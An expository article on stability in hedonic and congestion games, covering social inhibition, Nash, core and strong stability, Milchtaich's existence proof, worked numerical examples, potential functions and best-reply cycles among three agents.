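# Social inhibition and other preference conditions that guarantee stability in hedonic games, and what happens when they fail

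## Groups, group sizes and what makes a division stable

A hedonic game is a model of how a set of agents splits into groups. Each agent joins exactly one group and judges the outcome only by who is in it. The agents may be people, robots or computer programs. *Hedonic games* (Aziz and Savani, 2016) lists research teams, coalition governments and clusters in social networks among the things people have modelled this way.

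Most of the theory is about stability, which roughly means that once the agents have split into groups, no agent both wants to move and can. Some games have no stable division, so theorists look for conditions on preferences that guarantee one. The best-known condition on group size is social inhibition, which means that for any given task, each agent prefers to have fewer companions.

The idea comes from economics. Drèze and Greenberg (1980), in *Hedonic Coalitions*, gave each agent a utility that depends on the goods it consumes and the group it belongs to, and introduced two notions of stability against individual moves. Banerjee, Konishi and Sönmez (2001) and Bogomolnaia and Jackson (2002), in *The Stability of Hedonic Coalition Structures*, removed the goods, so that an agent's preferences depend only on its group. This is the form in use today.

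### What the agents rank

Students looking for shared flats, for example, care who their own flatmates are but not who lives with whom across town. A hedonic game no longer fits once the groups interfere with each other, say because two flats share a kitchen. *Stable and Budget-Feasible Coalition Formation for Clustered Federated Learning* (2026), which applies hedonic games to devices that train models in groups, likewise states that shared capacity or competition between groups calls for a different kind of game.

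A full ranking of groups is unwieldy because each of n agents could belong to 2^(n−1) different groups, or 16,384 when there are 15 agents. Under anonymous preferences, an agent cares how many are in its group but not who they are, so it has only 15 sizes to rank. Museum visitors choosing among equally good guides have such preferences, because the other visitors are strangers and they care only about the size of the crowd.

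Often, though, it also matters what the group is doing. Darmann and Lang (2017), in *Group Activity Selection Problems*, describe a workshop with a free afternoon and a choice between a hike, a bus trip and a table tennis competition. The bus passengers split the cost, so they want the bus full. The table tennis players want enough opponents, but not so many that they spend the afternoon waiting. In the task model, there is a fixed list of distinct tasks, and each agent ranks pairs of task and group size, such as "the bus with twenty" and "table tennis with four". The list always includes a void task, which means doing nothing. It is open to everyone and worth the same however many choose it, so no agent has to accept anything worse. If every agent finds all the real tasks interchangeable, agents rank them only by group size and the preferences are anonymous.

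Three conditions on preferences over group sizes recur. An agent has social inhibition (also called decreasing preferences) if, for every task, it likes a group of k − 1 at least as much as a group of k. It has increasing preferences if, for every task, it prefers the larger group. It has single-peaked preferences if it has a favourite size and likes other sizes less the further they are from it on either side. Social inhibition is the special case with the peak at one. All these conditions compare sizes within a single task, so an agent with social inhibition can still prefer a crowded bus to an empty hiking trail.

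### Who may move, and who may object

A division is Nash stable if no agent gains by moving alone to another group or to an open task, whether or not it is welcome there. Choosing a beach works like this, since the people already there can't turn a newcomer away. In the task model, an agent in a group of k on task a compares (a, k) with (b, m + 1) for every other task b, where m is the number of agents already on b and the extra 1 is the agent itself.

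Many groups can refuse new members. Brandt, Bullinger and Wilczynski (2022), in *Reaching Individually Stable Coalition Structures*, give the examples of the European Union and NATO, where admission requires the members' unanimous agreement, and shared flats, where every resident has to consent. A division is individually stable if no agent can gain by moving alone to a group whose members would be no worse off for the move. Under contractual individual stability, the members of the group that the agent wants to leave can also veto the move, as when a tenant cannot quit a joint lease without the flatmates' consent.

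A division is core stable if no set of agents can move together into a group that all of them strictly prefer to their present ones. In the task model, the new group also needs a task. It can take an open one, but because it cannot evict anyone, it can take an occupied one only if everyone already there is part of the group and gains too.

*A Taxonomy of Myopic Stability Concepts for Hedonic Games* (Sung and Dimitrov, 2005) gives a three-agent game in which different divisions are stable under different notions. Agent 1 most prefers being with only agent 2, then being alone, then being in the group of three, and finally being with only agent 3. Agents 2 and 3 both like the group of three best and being alone least, and each is indifferent between its two possible pairs. The three agents can be divided in five ways.

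| Division | Nash stable | Individually stable | Contractually individually stable | Core stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three alone | no | no | no | no |
| 1 with 2, 3 alone | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 1 with 3, 2 alone | no | no | no | no |
| 2 with 3, 1 alone | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| All three together | no | no | yes | no |

In the second row, agent 3 would like to join the pair, and under Nash stability it can. Agent 1 would be worse off, so under individual stability agent 1 can refuse. In the last row, agent 1 wants to leave. Agents 2 and 3 would be worse off without it, but only the contractual notion lets them stop it from leaving.

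Each added veto removes some of the moves a single agent can make, so a division that is stable without the veto is also stable with it. Nash stability therefore implies individual stability, which implies contractual individual stability, in every hedonic game.

Core stability does not fit into this chain. The second row of the table is core stable but not Nash stable. Conversely, suppose three neighbours like skat, a card game for three. A full table is worth 3 to each of them, sitting at the table alone or in a pair is worth −1, and staying at home is worth 0. If all three are at home, none of them gains by going to the table alone, so the division is Nash stable. It is not core stable, because all three would gain by going together.

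Core stability does not in general imply individual stability, because agents can be indifferent. Suppose agent 1 would like to join agent 2, and agent 2 doesn't mind either way. While they are apart, the division is core stable, because agent 2 would not strictly gain from a merger. But agent 1 can move without harming anybody, so the division is not individually stable, or even contractually individually stable. One way to guarantee individual stability is to use the strict core, which lets a group break away if one member strictly gains and the others lose nothing. Strict core stability implies both core and individual stability, as Aziz and Brandl (2012) show in *Existence of Stability in Hedonic Coalition Formation Games*. Another way is to assume that agents are never indifferent between two sizes of group on the same task. Core stability then does imply individual stability, because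 a newcomer who harms nobody in the group it joins benefits everybody there, so the newcomer and that group would break away together.

Contractual individual stability is the only kind of stability that can be achieved in every hedonic game. *Nash Welfare in Additively Separable Hedonic Games* (Pagano and Schlenga, 2026) restates this as a standard fact, and Sung and Dimitrov use the same argument for a somewhat stronger notion. All n agents start in one group, and an agent moves whenever it would be better off and no one would be worse off. Each agent has only 2^(n−1) groups to rank, so it can improve at most 2^(n−1) − 1 times. The moves therefore end after at most n(2^(n−1) − 1) steps, which is nine for three agents.

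This is a first example of a potential function, a number attached to each division that rises with every improving move, so that moves must end. Here the number is the sum of the agents' positions in their own rankings. But the guarantee comes from giving so many agents a veto that an unhappy one can be stuck, like agent 1 in the group of three.

### Flight and pursuit

Without vetoes, stability can be impossible even with two agents. Suppose there are two identical tasks, and an agent that does nothing gets 0. Agent 1 gets 2 for working alone and 1 for working with agent 2. Agent 2 gets 1 for working alone and 2 for working with agent 1.

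Neither agent stays idle, since working on either task gives a utility of at least 1. If they share a task, agent 1 moves to the empty one and raises its utility from 1 to 2. Agent 2, now alone with a utility of 1, follows and gets 2. Agent 1 then moves back, agent 2 follows again, and after four moves both are where they began. Two agents can be placed on two tasks and the void task in nine ways. In five of them at least one agent is idle and would rather work, in two the agents are together and agent 1 leaves, and in two they are on different tasks and agent 2 follows, so no division is Nash stable.

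If the agent already in a group can veto a newcomer, the chase stops at once. When the two agents are apart, agent 2 wants to join agent 1 but agent 1 refuses, so the division is individually stable. It is also core stable, because the only group agent 2 would prefer is the pair, which agent 1 doesn't want.

Darmann and Lang give a version with a single task, in which agent 1 is willing to work only alone and agent 2 only in company. Agent 1 starts working, agent 2 joins, and agent 1 now moves to the void task to avoid agent 2. Agent 2, left alone, quits too, so agent 1 returns and the cycle repeats.

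The instability comes from combining the two agents' preferences. Two agents like agent 1 would settle on separate tasks, and two like agent 2 would share one. It therefore makes sense to look for conditions that all the agents satisfy together.

### How many groups there can be

Whether such a condition is needed depends on how many groups can form. Suppose the agents have anonymous preferences and can always start another group of the same kind, as hikers can. They all go alone if they all like small groups best, and form one group if they all like large groups best. In both cases every agent has its favourite size, so no agent or set of agents could do better by moving, and the division is stable in every sense defined above without any further condition on preferences.

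Milchtaich and Winter (2001), in *Stability and Segregation in Group Formation*, faced the same problem in a model where people want to be among others similar to themselves. With no limit on the number of groups, only uniform groups would form, leaving nothing to explain, so they fixed the number. With two groups allowed, they found an example of five people for whom no division is stable. The people are represented as points in a plane, and the distance between two points measures how different those people are. If the differences can be laid out along a line, a stable division always exists. These preferences are not anonymous, but in general a limit on the number of groups forces agents who would otherwise form a group of their own to share one with others.

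In the task model, the description of a task includes how many groups can do it at once. Darmann and Lang call a task copyable if several groups can do it side by side. The hike is copyable without limit, while table tennis is not, because there is only one table. A limited number of places may still allow a stable division. Four people who like quiet and have two identical rooms will settle two to a room, since anyone who moved would be one of three. But if one room has a window, and some of the four would accept more company for the light while others wouldn't, group size alone no longer determines who goes where, and each move can give somebody else a reason to move. *Anonymous Hedonic Game for Task Allocation in a Large-Scale Multiple Agent System* (Jang, Shin and Tsourdos, 2017) proves that agents with social inhibition nonetheless reach a Nash stable division.

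When agents prefer different group sizes, a stable division may not exist even if they are free to form any group. Three agents who all want to be in a pair cannot all be in one, and when preferences vary, the agents who don't get their preferred size can make the other groups unstable. Brandt and colleagues constructed an anonymous game with 15 agents in which no division is even individually stable. The smallest example known before, by Bogomolnaia and Jackson, had 63.

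### Four questions to keep apart

A result about stability can answer any of four questions, and an answer to one often leaves the others open.

Existence means that a game has at least one stable division. The game of flight and pursuit has no Nash stable division, while the skat game has two, one with everyone at home and one with everyone at the table.

Convergence means that agents reach a stable division by moving one at a time. Some theorems allow any move that improves an agent's lot, while others assume best-reply moves, in which the agent goes to the option it likes best while all others stay put. Brandt and colleagues distinguish the claim that some sequence of moves leads to a stable division from the claim that every sequence does. The first is enough if somebody can direct the order of the moves. Without that direction, agents need the second to be sure of reaching a stable division,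 and otherwise depend on chance. In one of Milchtaich and Winter's models, the moves can cycle, but agents who move in random order almost surely escape the cycle eventually. Brandt and colleagues also describe cases where the only stable division puts everyone in one group and the agents' own moves can never produce it.

Core stability adds the requirement that no group wants to break away together. The neighbours who stay at home have no reason to move one by one, but a single telephone call would be enough for them to agree to move together. How much this matters depends on whether the agents can talk to each other and trust what they hear. For many preferences the core is empty, which means that in every possible division some group wants to break away.

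Efficiency is how good a division is, usually measured by global utility, the sum of all agents' utilities. The sum within one group is that group's social utility. A weaker criterion is Pareto optimality, which means that no other division makes some agent better off and none worse off. A stable division can be inefficient. The neighbours have a global utility of 0 at home and would have 9 at the table, yet both divisions are Nash stable. Efficiency doesn't guarantee stability either. The two agents in the game of flight and pursuit have a global utility of 3, the maximum possible, whether they are together or apart, but under free movement they never stop moving.

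## Agents who prefer small groups and share a fixed list of tasks

Social inhibition guarantees a Nash stable division even when there are too few tasks for everyone to work alone.

Written out, the condition is that for every agent i, every task t and all group sizes p and q with p < q,

(t, p) ⪰ᵢ (t, q),

where ⪰ᵢ stands for "agent i likes at least as much as". An agent that doesn't care about company at all also satisfies it, because ties are fine. The void task satisfies it automatically.

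Social inhibition lets agents rank the tasks differently. Jang and colleagues give the example of an agent that would rather do the first task in a group of three than do the second alone, and is indifferent between doing the first in a group of four and doing the second alone. This agent has social inhibition, but would not if it also preferred doing the second task in a pair to doing it alone. With three agents and two tasks, there are six pairs of task and group size, which an agent could rank in 720 ways without ties. Of these rankings, 20 satisfy social inhibition, and each agent may have a different one.

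Such preferences are natural when a task uses up something scarce. *Group Activity Selection Problem* (Darmann, Elkind and colleagues, 2014) introduced the task model and gave table tennis at a single table as an example. Jang and colleagues point to robots that get in each other's way. In both cases the condition concerns what each agent gets, so the group's total can still grow. If a task is worth 6 to a lone agent, 5 each to two agents and 4 each to three, every newcomer makes the others worse off, but the total rises from 6 to 10 to 12.

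### Why a stable division always exists

Milchtaich (1996), in *Congestion Games with Player-Specific Payoff Functions*, proved that agents with social inhibition have at least one Nash stable division, whatever the number of agents and tasks. In a congestion game, players choose among shared facilities, and each player's payoff depends on how many others choose the same one. "Player-specific" means that two players at the same facility may get different payoffs. Quint and Shubik (1994), in *A Model of Migration*, independently found the same result for animals choosing territories.

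Milchtaich also had animals in mind. In a 1979 experiment, Manfred Milinski fed six sticklebacks from the two ends of a tank, and on average the fish divided themselves in proportion to the food at each end. If one end supplies two thirds of the food, for example, four fish go there and two go to the other end, and each gets a sixth of the total. A fish that left the larger group would share a third of the food with two others and get only a ninth of the total. Milchtaich's theorem implies that a stable arrangement exists for any number of fish and feeding places. This holds even if the fish differ in what they like to eat and how much they fear predators, as long as all the fish at the same place feed at the same rate.

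The proof adds the agents one at a time. Suppose the first k − 1 agents have reached a Nash stable division, and call the number of agents on each task at that point the task's old size. Agent k then makes its best-reply move, say to task A. Task A now has one agent more than its old size, and every other task is still at its old size.

Agents on the other tasks have no new reason to move, because their groups are the same size as before and no other task has become smaller. Only the agents on A might want to leave. If one does, it moves to the task it likes best, say B, which returns A to its old size and leaves B with one extra agent. If an agent on B then wants to leave, it moves in the same way. At every point, at most one task has an extra agent, and only the agents on that task can want to move. If an agent moves to the void task, the chain ends, because agents on the void task don't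 care how many others are there.

No agent moves twice during the same arrival. When an agent joins task B, B has one more agent than it had before the arrival, and every other task has the same number as before. For the rest of the arrival, B will not exceed its current size and no other task will fall below its own. The agent chose B when B was at its most crowded and the alternatives were at their least crowded, so under social inhibition the agent has no reason to leave if B shrinks or another task grows.

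The chain therefore ends after at most k moves, one by the newcomer and at most one by each of the k − 1 others. The resulting division is Nash stable:

- Agents who moved are still on their best option.
- Agents who did not move, and whose task is at its old size, were content before the newcomer came, and no alternative has improved since.
- Agents who did not move and are on the overfull task are content too, or the chain would have continued.

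The next agent can now arrive. Adding up all the arrivals gives at most

1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2 moves.

For 100 agents this is 5,050. With five tasks and the void task, there are 6^100 ways to divide those agents, or roughly 10^78, so the procedure is much faster than trying every division.

The bound is somewhat loose, since it allows six moves with three agents but there can never be more than five. Six moves would require the second agent to push out the first, and the third agent's arrival to make both of the others move. But the second agent can push out the first only by choosing to share the first agent's task when it could have had any other task to itself. An agent that makes this choice will also stay when the third agent joins its task.

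The argument would fail if agents liked company. An agent that joined a task would make it more attractive to agents elsewhere, and each one that followed would leave its old group smaller than before, so the remaining members might then want to leave too. Konishi, LeBreton and Weber (1997), in *Equilibria in a model with partial rivalry*, list three assumptions behind the theorem and show that a Nash stable division may not exist if any of them fails. An agent's payoff must not depend on what happens in other groups, it must depend on the number of companions and not on who they are, and it must not rise when another agent joins. The game of flight and pursuit violates the third assumption, because agent 2 likes company.

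### A worked example

Three agents each choose task A or task B. Each agent has its own value for each task and gets its value for the task it chose, divided by the number of agents on that task.

| | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 12 | 10 |
| Agent 2 | 20 | 8 |
| Agent 3 | 10 | 9 |

All these values are positive, so nobody chooses the void task. If the agents arrive in numerical order, they make four moves.

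| Move | What the agent would get on A | What it would get on B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 arrives | 12, alone | 10, alone | A |
| Agent 2 arrives | 10, with agent 1 | 8, alone | A |
| Agent 1 reconsiders | 6, with agent 2 | 10, alone | B |
| Agent 3 arrives | 5, with agent 2 | 4.5, with agent 1 | A |

When agent 2 joins A, agent 1 moves to B. Agent 3 then joins A, and nobody else moves. Agent 2 now gets 10 instead of 20, but would get only 4 on B. Agent 1 gets 10 alone on B and would get only 4 as the third agent on A. The division with agents 2 and 3 on A and agent 1 on B is therefore Nash stable.

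This example has three Nash stable divisions. Khanchouche, Sbabou and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Equilibria in Two-Resource Congestion Games with Player-Specific Payoff Functions*, give a method for finding all such divisions when there are two tasks. For each agent, they find the largest group on A in which the agent would stay when everybody else is on B. Here that size is two for all three agents. Each would rather be one of two on A than one of two on B, but would rather have B to itself than be the third on A. Every stable division therefore has two agents on A and one on B, and since the three agents have the same limit, any two of them can be the pair on A.

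| On A | On B | Agent 1 gets | Agent 2 gets | Agent 3 gets | Global utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 25 |
| 1 and 2 | 3 | 6 | 10 | 9 | 25 |
| 1 and 3 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 5 | 19 |

The order of arrival determines which of these divisions the procedure reaches. Of the six possible orders, three lead to the first division, three lead to the second, and none leads to the third.

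Agent 1 moved twice in the example because it did not look ahead when it first chose A. In *Crowding Games are Sequentially Solvable*, Milchtaich (1998) studied agents who choose once, in a fixed order, but foresee how those after them will respond. If no agent is indifferent between options on different tasks, the result is again Nash stable, whatever the order. In the example, if agent 1 takes A, agent 2 will join it and agent 3 will take B, leaving agent 1 with 6. If agent 1 takes B, the other two will share A and agent 1 will get 10. Agent 1 therefore chooses B, and the three agents reach the first division in three moves.

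### One theorem, three times

Researchers on hedonic games proved the theorem separately. Darmann and colleagues did so for agents who either approve or disapprove of each combination of task and group size. In this setting, an agent with decreasing preferences has a maximum group size for each task and approves of every group up to that size.

Andreas Darmann later extended the result to agents who rank all the pairs without ties, and gave an algorithm. Every agent starts on the void task. In each round, the algorithm moves an agent that would rather be elsewhere to its favourite available task. If an agent already there now finds the task too crowded, that agent returns to the void task and chooses next. The number of agents on a task never falls from one round to the next, and Darmann uses this to show that each agent chooses a given task at a given group size at most once. With n agents,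 m tasks and n possible sizes, the algorithm therefore ends after at most mn² rounds.

This is essentially Milchtaich's procedure with a different way of counting. The agents still on the void task are the newcomers, and a displaced agent always moves next. Milchtaich's argument that no agent moves more than once per arrival also applies, so the algorithm needs at most n(n + 1)/2 rounds. For 100 agents and five tasks, that lowers the limit from 50,000 rounds to 5,050.

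Jang and colleagues started from Darmann's result, allowed ties, and introduced the name "single-peaked-at-one" for social inhibition. Their proof also adds agents one at a time. For each agent, they count how many more companions it would accept before it wanted to leave. In the first stable division of the example, agent 1 would accept one more on B, because it would still get 5 there and only 4 on A. Agent 3 would accept none, because a third agent on A would cut its share to 3⅓, and it could get 4.5 on B. A division is Nash stable exactly when no agent's count is negative. A newcomer lowers the count of everybody else on its task by one. If somebody leaves in response, the newcomer can accept at least one more companion, so nobody who arrives later in the same chain can push it out.

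Jang and colleagues also get a bound of n(n + 1)/2, which they present as an improvement on Darmann's. It is lower than Darmann's by a factor of about 2m, but Milchtaich had published the same bound two decades earlier, in a paper they do not cite. Their main contribution is an algorithm that lets robots reach a stable division without a central controller.

The three versions differ less than their wording suggests. Milchtaich gives each agent a numerical payoff, while Darmann uses rankings. But the proof only compares two options for the same agent, so it also works for rankings, with or without ties, and Khanchouche and colleagues restate the game in that form. Agents also don't all need access to every task. Van Megen, Facchini and colleagues (1996) point out in *Strong Nash Equilibria and the Potential Maximizer* that Quint and Shubik let each player have its own list of options. In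 the task model, an agent that cannot do a task ranks it below doing nothing.

*The Complexity of Multiplayer Colonel Blotto Games with Player-Specific Values* (2026) studies games in which players spread their resources over several battlefields and may value the same battlefield differently. If each player has only one unit, choosing where to send it is the same as choosing a task. For this case, the paper uses Milchtaich's version of the theorem to show that a Nash stable outcome exists and that an algorithm can find one in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the game.

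### When several agents move together

Even in a Nash stable division, the neighbours who like skat could all gain by moving together. Social inhibition rules this out under Darmann's definition of core stability, which lets a group start a task or join an existing one but not evict anyone.

Suppose a division is Nash stable and a group considers moving to task t. If t is occupied, the group includes its present occupants, who cannot strictly gain because the move would only make t more crowded. If t is empty, no member would prefer sharing it with the others to having it alone, and Nash stability means that no member would gain even by having it alone. The group therefore has no reason to move, so the division is core stable.

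When agents strictly prefer smaller groups, those already sharing a task never welcome a newcomer. A division of agents among tasks is therefore core stable as long as nobody would rather have an empty task to themselves or do nothing. Darmann found that core stability and individual stability coincide here for the same reason. Contractual individual stability also coincides with them, because nobody objects when a companion leaves.

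In the worked example, the three agents can divide themselves among A, B and the void task in 27 ways. Exactly twelve of these are core stable, those in which neither A nor B is empty, and only three are Nash stable. In one division that is core stable but not Nash stable, agent 1 has A to itself, agent 2 has B to itself, and agent 3 does nothing, although it would rather join either of them. This division would last only if agents 1 and 2 could keep agent 3 out.

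Darmann's definition of a group move also excludes swaps. In the third stable division of the example, agents 1 and 3 are on A and agent 2 is on B. If agents 1 and 2 changed places, agent 1 would go from 6 to 10 and agent 2 from 8 to 10, while agent 3 would still get 5. Neither agent 1 nor agent 2 would gain by moving alone, since agent 1 would get only 5 by joining agent 2 on B, and agent 2 would get 6⅔ as the third agent on A. Two people who can talk to each other would agree to the swap, but the definition does not count it as a group move because the two agents end up on different tasks and each takes a place that the other has to leave.

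A division is a strong Nash equilibrium if no set of agents can all gain by changing tasks at the same time, even if they move to different tasks or swap with each other. Konishi and colleagues proved that such a division always exists under their three assumptions.

Milchtaich's 1998 paper gives a short argument for why. Suppose the agents are in a Nash stable division, and some of them change tasks at the same time and every mover gains. No mover can have gone to the void task, since it could have made that move alone and would not have gained. No real task can have grown either. If one had, at least one mover would have joined it and would now be in a group at least as large as if it had gone there alone. Going there alone would not have made it better off, so going there with others cannot have done so. Since no real task grew and nobody went to the void task, every group is the same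 size as before, and the agents who stayed put get exactly what they got before.

The new division is therefore better for the movers and no worse for anybody else. It is also Nash stable, because everybody is at least as well off as before and the alternatives are the same. Agents who start in a Nash stable division can keep making such exchanges, but there are only finitely many divisions and none can recur, so the exchanges must end in a strong Nash equilibrium. In the example, a single swap turns the third division into the first, from which no set of agents can gain by moving.

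### Agents with identical payoffs

If all agents get the same payoffs, there is a simpler proof, and it gives a stronger result. Write v_t(k) for what each agent on task t gets when k agents are on it, and n_t for the number of agents there. In 1973 Robert Rosenthal defined the potential function

P = Σ_t [v_t(1) + v_t(2) + … + v_t(n_t)],

where the sum runs over all the tasks. One can picture the agents on each task as having arrived one after another, and P as the sum of what each of them got on arrival.

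When an agent moves from task a to task b, the last term for a, which is v_a(n_a), drops out of the sum, and the new term v_b(n_b + 1) enters it. P therefore changes by

v_b(n_b + 1) − v_a(n_a),

which is exactly what the agent gains by moving. Every improving move therefore raises P, so the moves must end, and they end in a Nash stable division.

Suppose all three agents in the example valued A at 12 and B at 10, as agent 1 does.

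| Agents on A | Agents on B | Potential | Global utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 12 + 6 + 4 = 22 | 12 |
| 2 | 1 | 12 + 6 + 10 = 28 | 22 |
| 1 | 2 | 12 + 10 + 5 = 27 | 22 |
| 0 | 3 | 10 + 5 + 3⅓ = 18⅓ | 10 |

If all three agents start on A, each gets 4. When one moves to B, it gets 10, a gain of 6, and the potential rises from 22 to 28. No agent can then gain by moving. If instead one agent starts on A and two on B, an agent that moves from B to A goes from 5 to 6, and the potential rises from 27 to 28, while global utility stays at 22. The potential changes by the amount the moving agent gains, which can differ from the change in global utility.

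Milchtaich's proof for agents with different payoffs relies on agents arriving one at a time and on a displaced agent always moving next. The argument for identical payoffs works even if all the agents are present from the start, move in any order, and make improving moves that are not their best. It also does not require v_t(k) to fall as k rises (social inhibition), so it covers identical agents who like company.

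Van Megen and colleagues found that if agents have identical payoffs that do not rise with group size, three sets of divisions coincide: the Nash stable ones, the strong Nash equilibria and those with the highest potential. Their example is identical bees choosing among flowers, where more bees on a flower means less nectar for each. Swaps cannot upset a Nash stable division here, because two bees with the same payoffs cannot both gain by changing places.

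When agents value the tasks differently, a sum common to all agents no longer measures one agent's gain. Milchtaich gives examples of games with social inhibition that have no potential function. In one of them, three agents can keep making best-reply moves forever, even though stable divisions exist.

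## Three agents who can keep moving although stable divisions exist

Milchtaich's example of endless best-reply moves needs only three agents and three tasks. In a group of k on task j, agent i gets

((j − i) mod 3)(1/k − 2/3) + 1,

where "mod 3" means the remainder after division by 3. The exception is the task with the agent's own number, which is worth −9 to it. (Milchtaich's own values are all lower by 1. Adding 1 leaves every agent's ranking of the tasks as it was, and it means that doing nothing, at 0, is never tempting.) That leaves each agent with two tasks it would consider.

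| | Favourite | Second choice |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | task 3 | task 2 |
| Agent 2 | task 1 | task 3 |
| Agent 3 | task 2 | task 1 |
| Utility alone | 5/3 | 4/3 |
| Utility with one other | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| Utility with two others | 1/3 | 2/3 |

All three agents have social inhibition, but company lowers an agent's utility by 1 on its favourite task and by only 1/2 on its second choice. An agent therefore prefers its favourite task if it would be alone on either, and its second choice if it would have a companion on either.

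### Six moves and back to the start

In the division (2, 1, 1), agent 1 is on task 2 and agents 2 and 3 are on task 1. From there, the agents can make the following best-reply moves.

| Division | Move | The mover's utility |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 1) | Agent 1 goes to task 3, which is empty | 4/3 → 5/3 |
| (3, 1, 1) | Agent 2 joins agent 1 on task 3 | 2/3 → 5/6 |
| (3, 3, 1) | Agent 3 goes to task 2, which is empty | 4/3 → 5/3 |
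| (3, 3, 2) | Agent 1 joins agent 3 on task 2 | 2/3 → 5/6 |
| (2, 3, 2) | Agent 2 goes to task 1, which is empty | 4/3 → 5/3 |
| (2, 1, 2) | Agent 3 joins agent 2 on task 1 | 2/3 → 5/6 |

The sixth move leads back to (2, 1, 1). Every move helps the agent that makes it, and every second move takes a full point from another agent by giving it a companion on its favourite task. No potential function can exist here, because its value would have to rise with each of the six moves and still return to where it started.

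The agents move in the order 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3, so requiring them to take turns would not stop them. Milchtaich also showed that, without ties, any endless sequence of best replies by three agents must eventually settle into a six-move cycle of this form.

### Two stable divisions, one better for everybody

In (3, 1, 2), every agent is alone on its favourite task and gets 5/3, the most it can ever get, so this division is Nash stable. The division (2, 3, 1), where every agent is alone on its second choice and gets 4/3, is also Nash stable, because an agent that moved to its favourite task would share it with another agent and get only 2/3.

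Agents who move one at a time, and only when they gain, can't get from the worse division to the better one, because no agent gains by moving first. Two agents can't get there by trading tasks either. If agents 1 and 2 traded, agent 2 would end up on task 2, which is worth −9 to it. To reach the better division, all three agents have to change tasks at once.

Darmann's version of core stability allows the worse division because it does not count trades. Strong Nash equilibrium rules that division out, and the strong equilibrium that Konishi and colleagues guarantee is (3, 1, 2).

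Milchtaich's 1998 paper gives a way to check whether a Nash stable division is strong. In such a division, a group of movers can all gain only by taking over each other's places. To apply the check, one draws an arrow from each agent to every agent whose place it would rather have. If the arrows form a loop, the agents on it can all gain by moving along it. Otherwise, no joint move can help everyone who moves, so the division is strong. In (2, 3, 1), the arrows form a loop because agent 1 envies agent 2, agent 2 envies agent 3, and agent 3 envies agent 1.

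If the agents had arrived one at a time, each would have found its favourite task free, because their three favourites are different. They would have reached (3, 1, 2) in three moves, in any order. In this game, both the cycle and the worse division depend on where the agents start.

Agents who arrive one at a time can still end up in a bad division, even if they look ahead. In another of Milchtaich's examples, agent 1 foresees that agent 3 will crowd it out of its favourite task, so it takes its second choice, which is agent 3's favourite. Agent 3 ends up alone on the task agent 1 wanted, and both would gain by trading places.

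### Chance in place of a guarantee

Some best-reply moves lead out of the cycle. At each of the six divisions, two agents want to move. One agent's move continues the cycle, and the other's would end it by taking that agent to an empty task. At (2, 1, 1), for example, agent 2 could move to task 3 before agent 1 does, which would lead to the worse stable division. At (3, 1, 1), agent 3 could move to task 2, which would lead to the better one. The exits alternate between these two stable divisions all around the cycle.

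Milchtaich proved that every game with social inhibition has such exits. From any starting division, some sequence of at most

r · n(n + 1)/2

best-reply moves leads to a Nash stable division, where r is the number of tasks, counting the void task if anybody might choose it. Games in which some best-reply path leads from every division to a stable one are called weakly acyclic.

The proof starts with every agent fixed in place and frees them one at a time. Suppose the free agents are content, and the next agent freed leaves task X for its best reply, task Y. Task Y now has one agent too many, which can start the same chain of displaced agents as in the existence proof, with each agent moving at most once. But task X may be one agent short, which could not happen when newcomers came from outside. An agent on another task may want to fill that place, and its move would open a place on its old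 task that may attract another agent.

In this second chain each mover only fills a gap, so no agent is pushed out. Utilities can therefore only rise, and an agent that returned to a task it had left would get no more than it had there before. So no agent returns, and each moves at most r − 1 times. With k agents free, the two chains together take at most k + k(r − 1) = rk moves, and summing over all n agents gives the bound.

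If the order of moves is random, the agents will eventually follow such a path. Suppose every discontented agent has a probability of at least ε of moving next, and from every division some path of at most L moves leads to a stable one. Then the agents reach a stable division within any stretch of L moves with a probability of at least ε^L. The chance that they fail in m such stretches in a row is at most (1 − ε^L)^m, which tends to zero as m grows, so they settle with probability one.

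This argument gives only a very loose bound on how long the agents take to stop. For three agents and three tasks, L is 18, and if ε is 1/3, the argument guarantees only a one in 387 million chance of stopping in every 18 moves. The actual game ends much sooner. If the two discontented agents are equally likely to move next, each move has an even chance of ending the cycle, so the cycle takes two moves to end on average, and the chance that it lasts more than ten moves is 1 in 1,024. Starting from (2, 1, 1), the agents end up in the worse division with probability 2/3 and in the better one with probability 1/3.

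Ackermann and Röglin (2008), in *On the Convergence Time of the Best Response Dynamics*, worked out the convergence time for larger games of this kind. In these games, n tasks form a circle and each of n agents chooses between two neighbouring tasks. Best replies can cycle forever only if every agent ranks its two tasks as in Milchtaich's game and all the favourites lie in the same direction round the circle.

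When all the agents do fit the pattern, there are again two stable divisions, one with everybody on their favourite and one with everybody on their second choice. In any other division, as many agents want to switch to their favourite as want to leave it, so the number of agents on their favourites follows a random walk, going up or down by one with equal probability until it reaches 0 or n. If i agents start on their favourites, the walk takes i(n − i) moves on average and ends in the better division with probability i/n. For example, if 50 of 100 agents start on their favourites, the walk takes 2,500 moves on average and has an even chance of ending in the division they all prefer.

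Ackermann and Röglin conjectured that, for games in general, the average number of moves can grow faster than any polynomial in the size of the game. On a circle, each task with one agent too many is matched by a task with one too few, and these imbalances can only cancel out. Ackermann and Röglin constructed games in which the imbalances can also multiply. In simulations with up to 171,125 agents, the average number of moves appeared to grow this fast, but they could not prove that it does. Convergence with probability one may therefore be of little practical use in a large game.

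### When every order of moves ends

With only two options, social inhibition does guarantee that every sequence of improving moves ends. To prove this, Milchtaich supposes that the agents go round a cycle and considers a move that brings task 2 to its largest size in the cycle. Task 1 is then at its smallest. The agent that moved preferred task 2 at its most crowded to task 1 at its least crowded, so it will never want to go back. But every agent that moves in a cycle must eventually go back, so there can be no cycle.

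Doing nothing counts as one of the two options. With two tasks and the void task, even two agents can cycle if they accept any improvement. Suppose agent 1 gets 2 from doing task A alone, −1 from doing it with agent 2, and 1 from task B in either case. Agent 2 has the same preferences with A and B swapped. Initially, agent 1 is idle and agent 2 is on B.

1. Agent 1 joins B, and agent 2 quits.
2. Agent 1 moves to A, and agent 2 joins it there.
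3. Agent 1 quits, and agent 2 returns to B.

Each of these six moves makes the mover better off, but in four of them the mover had a better option. Two agents who always make their best available move eventually stop moving. When one joins the other's task, the other may leave, but its departure only makes the task more attractive to the agent that joined.

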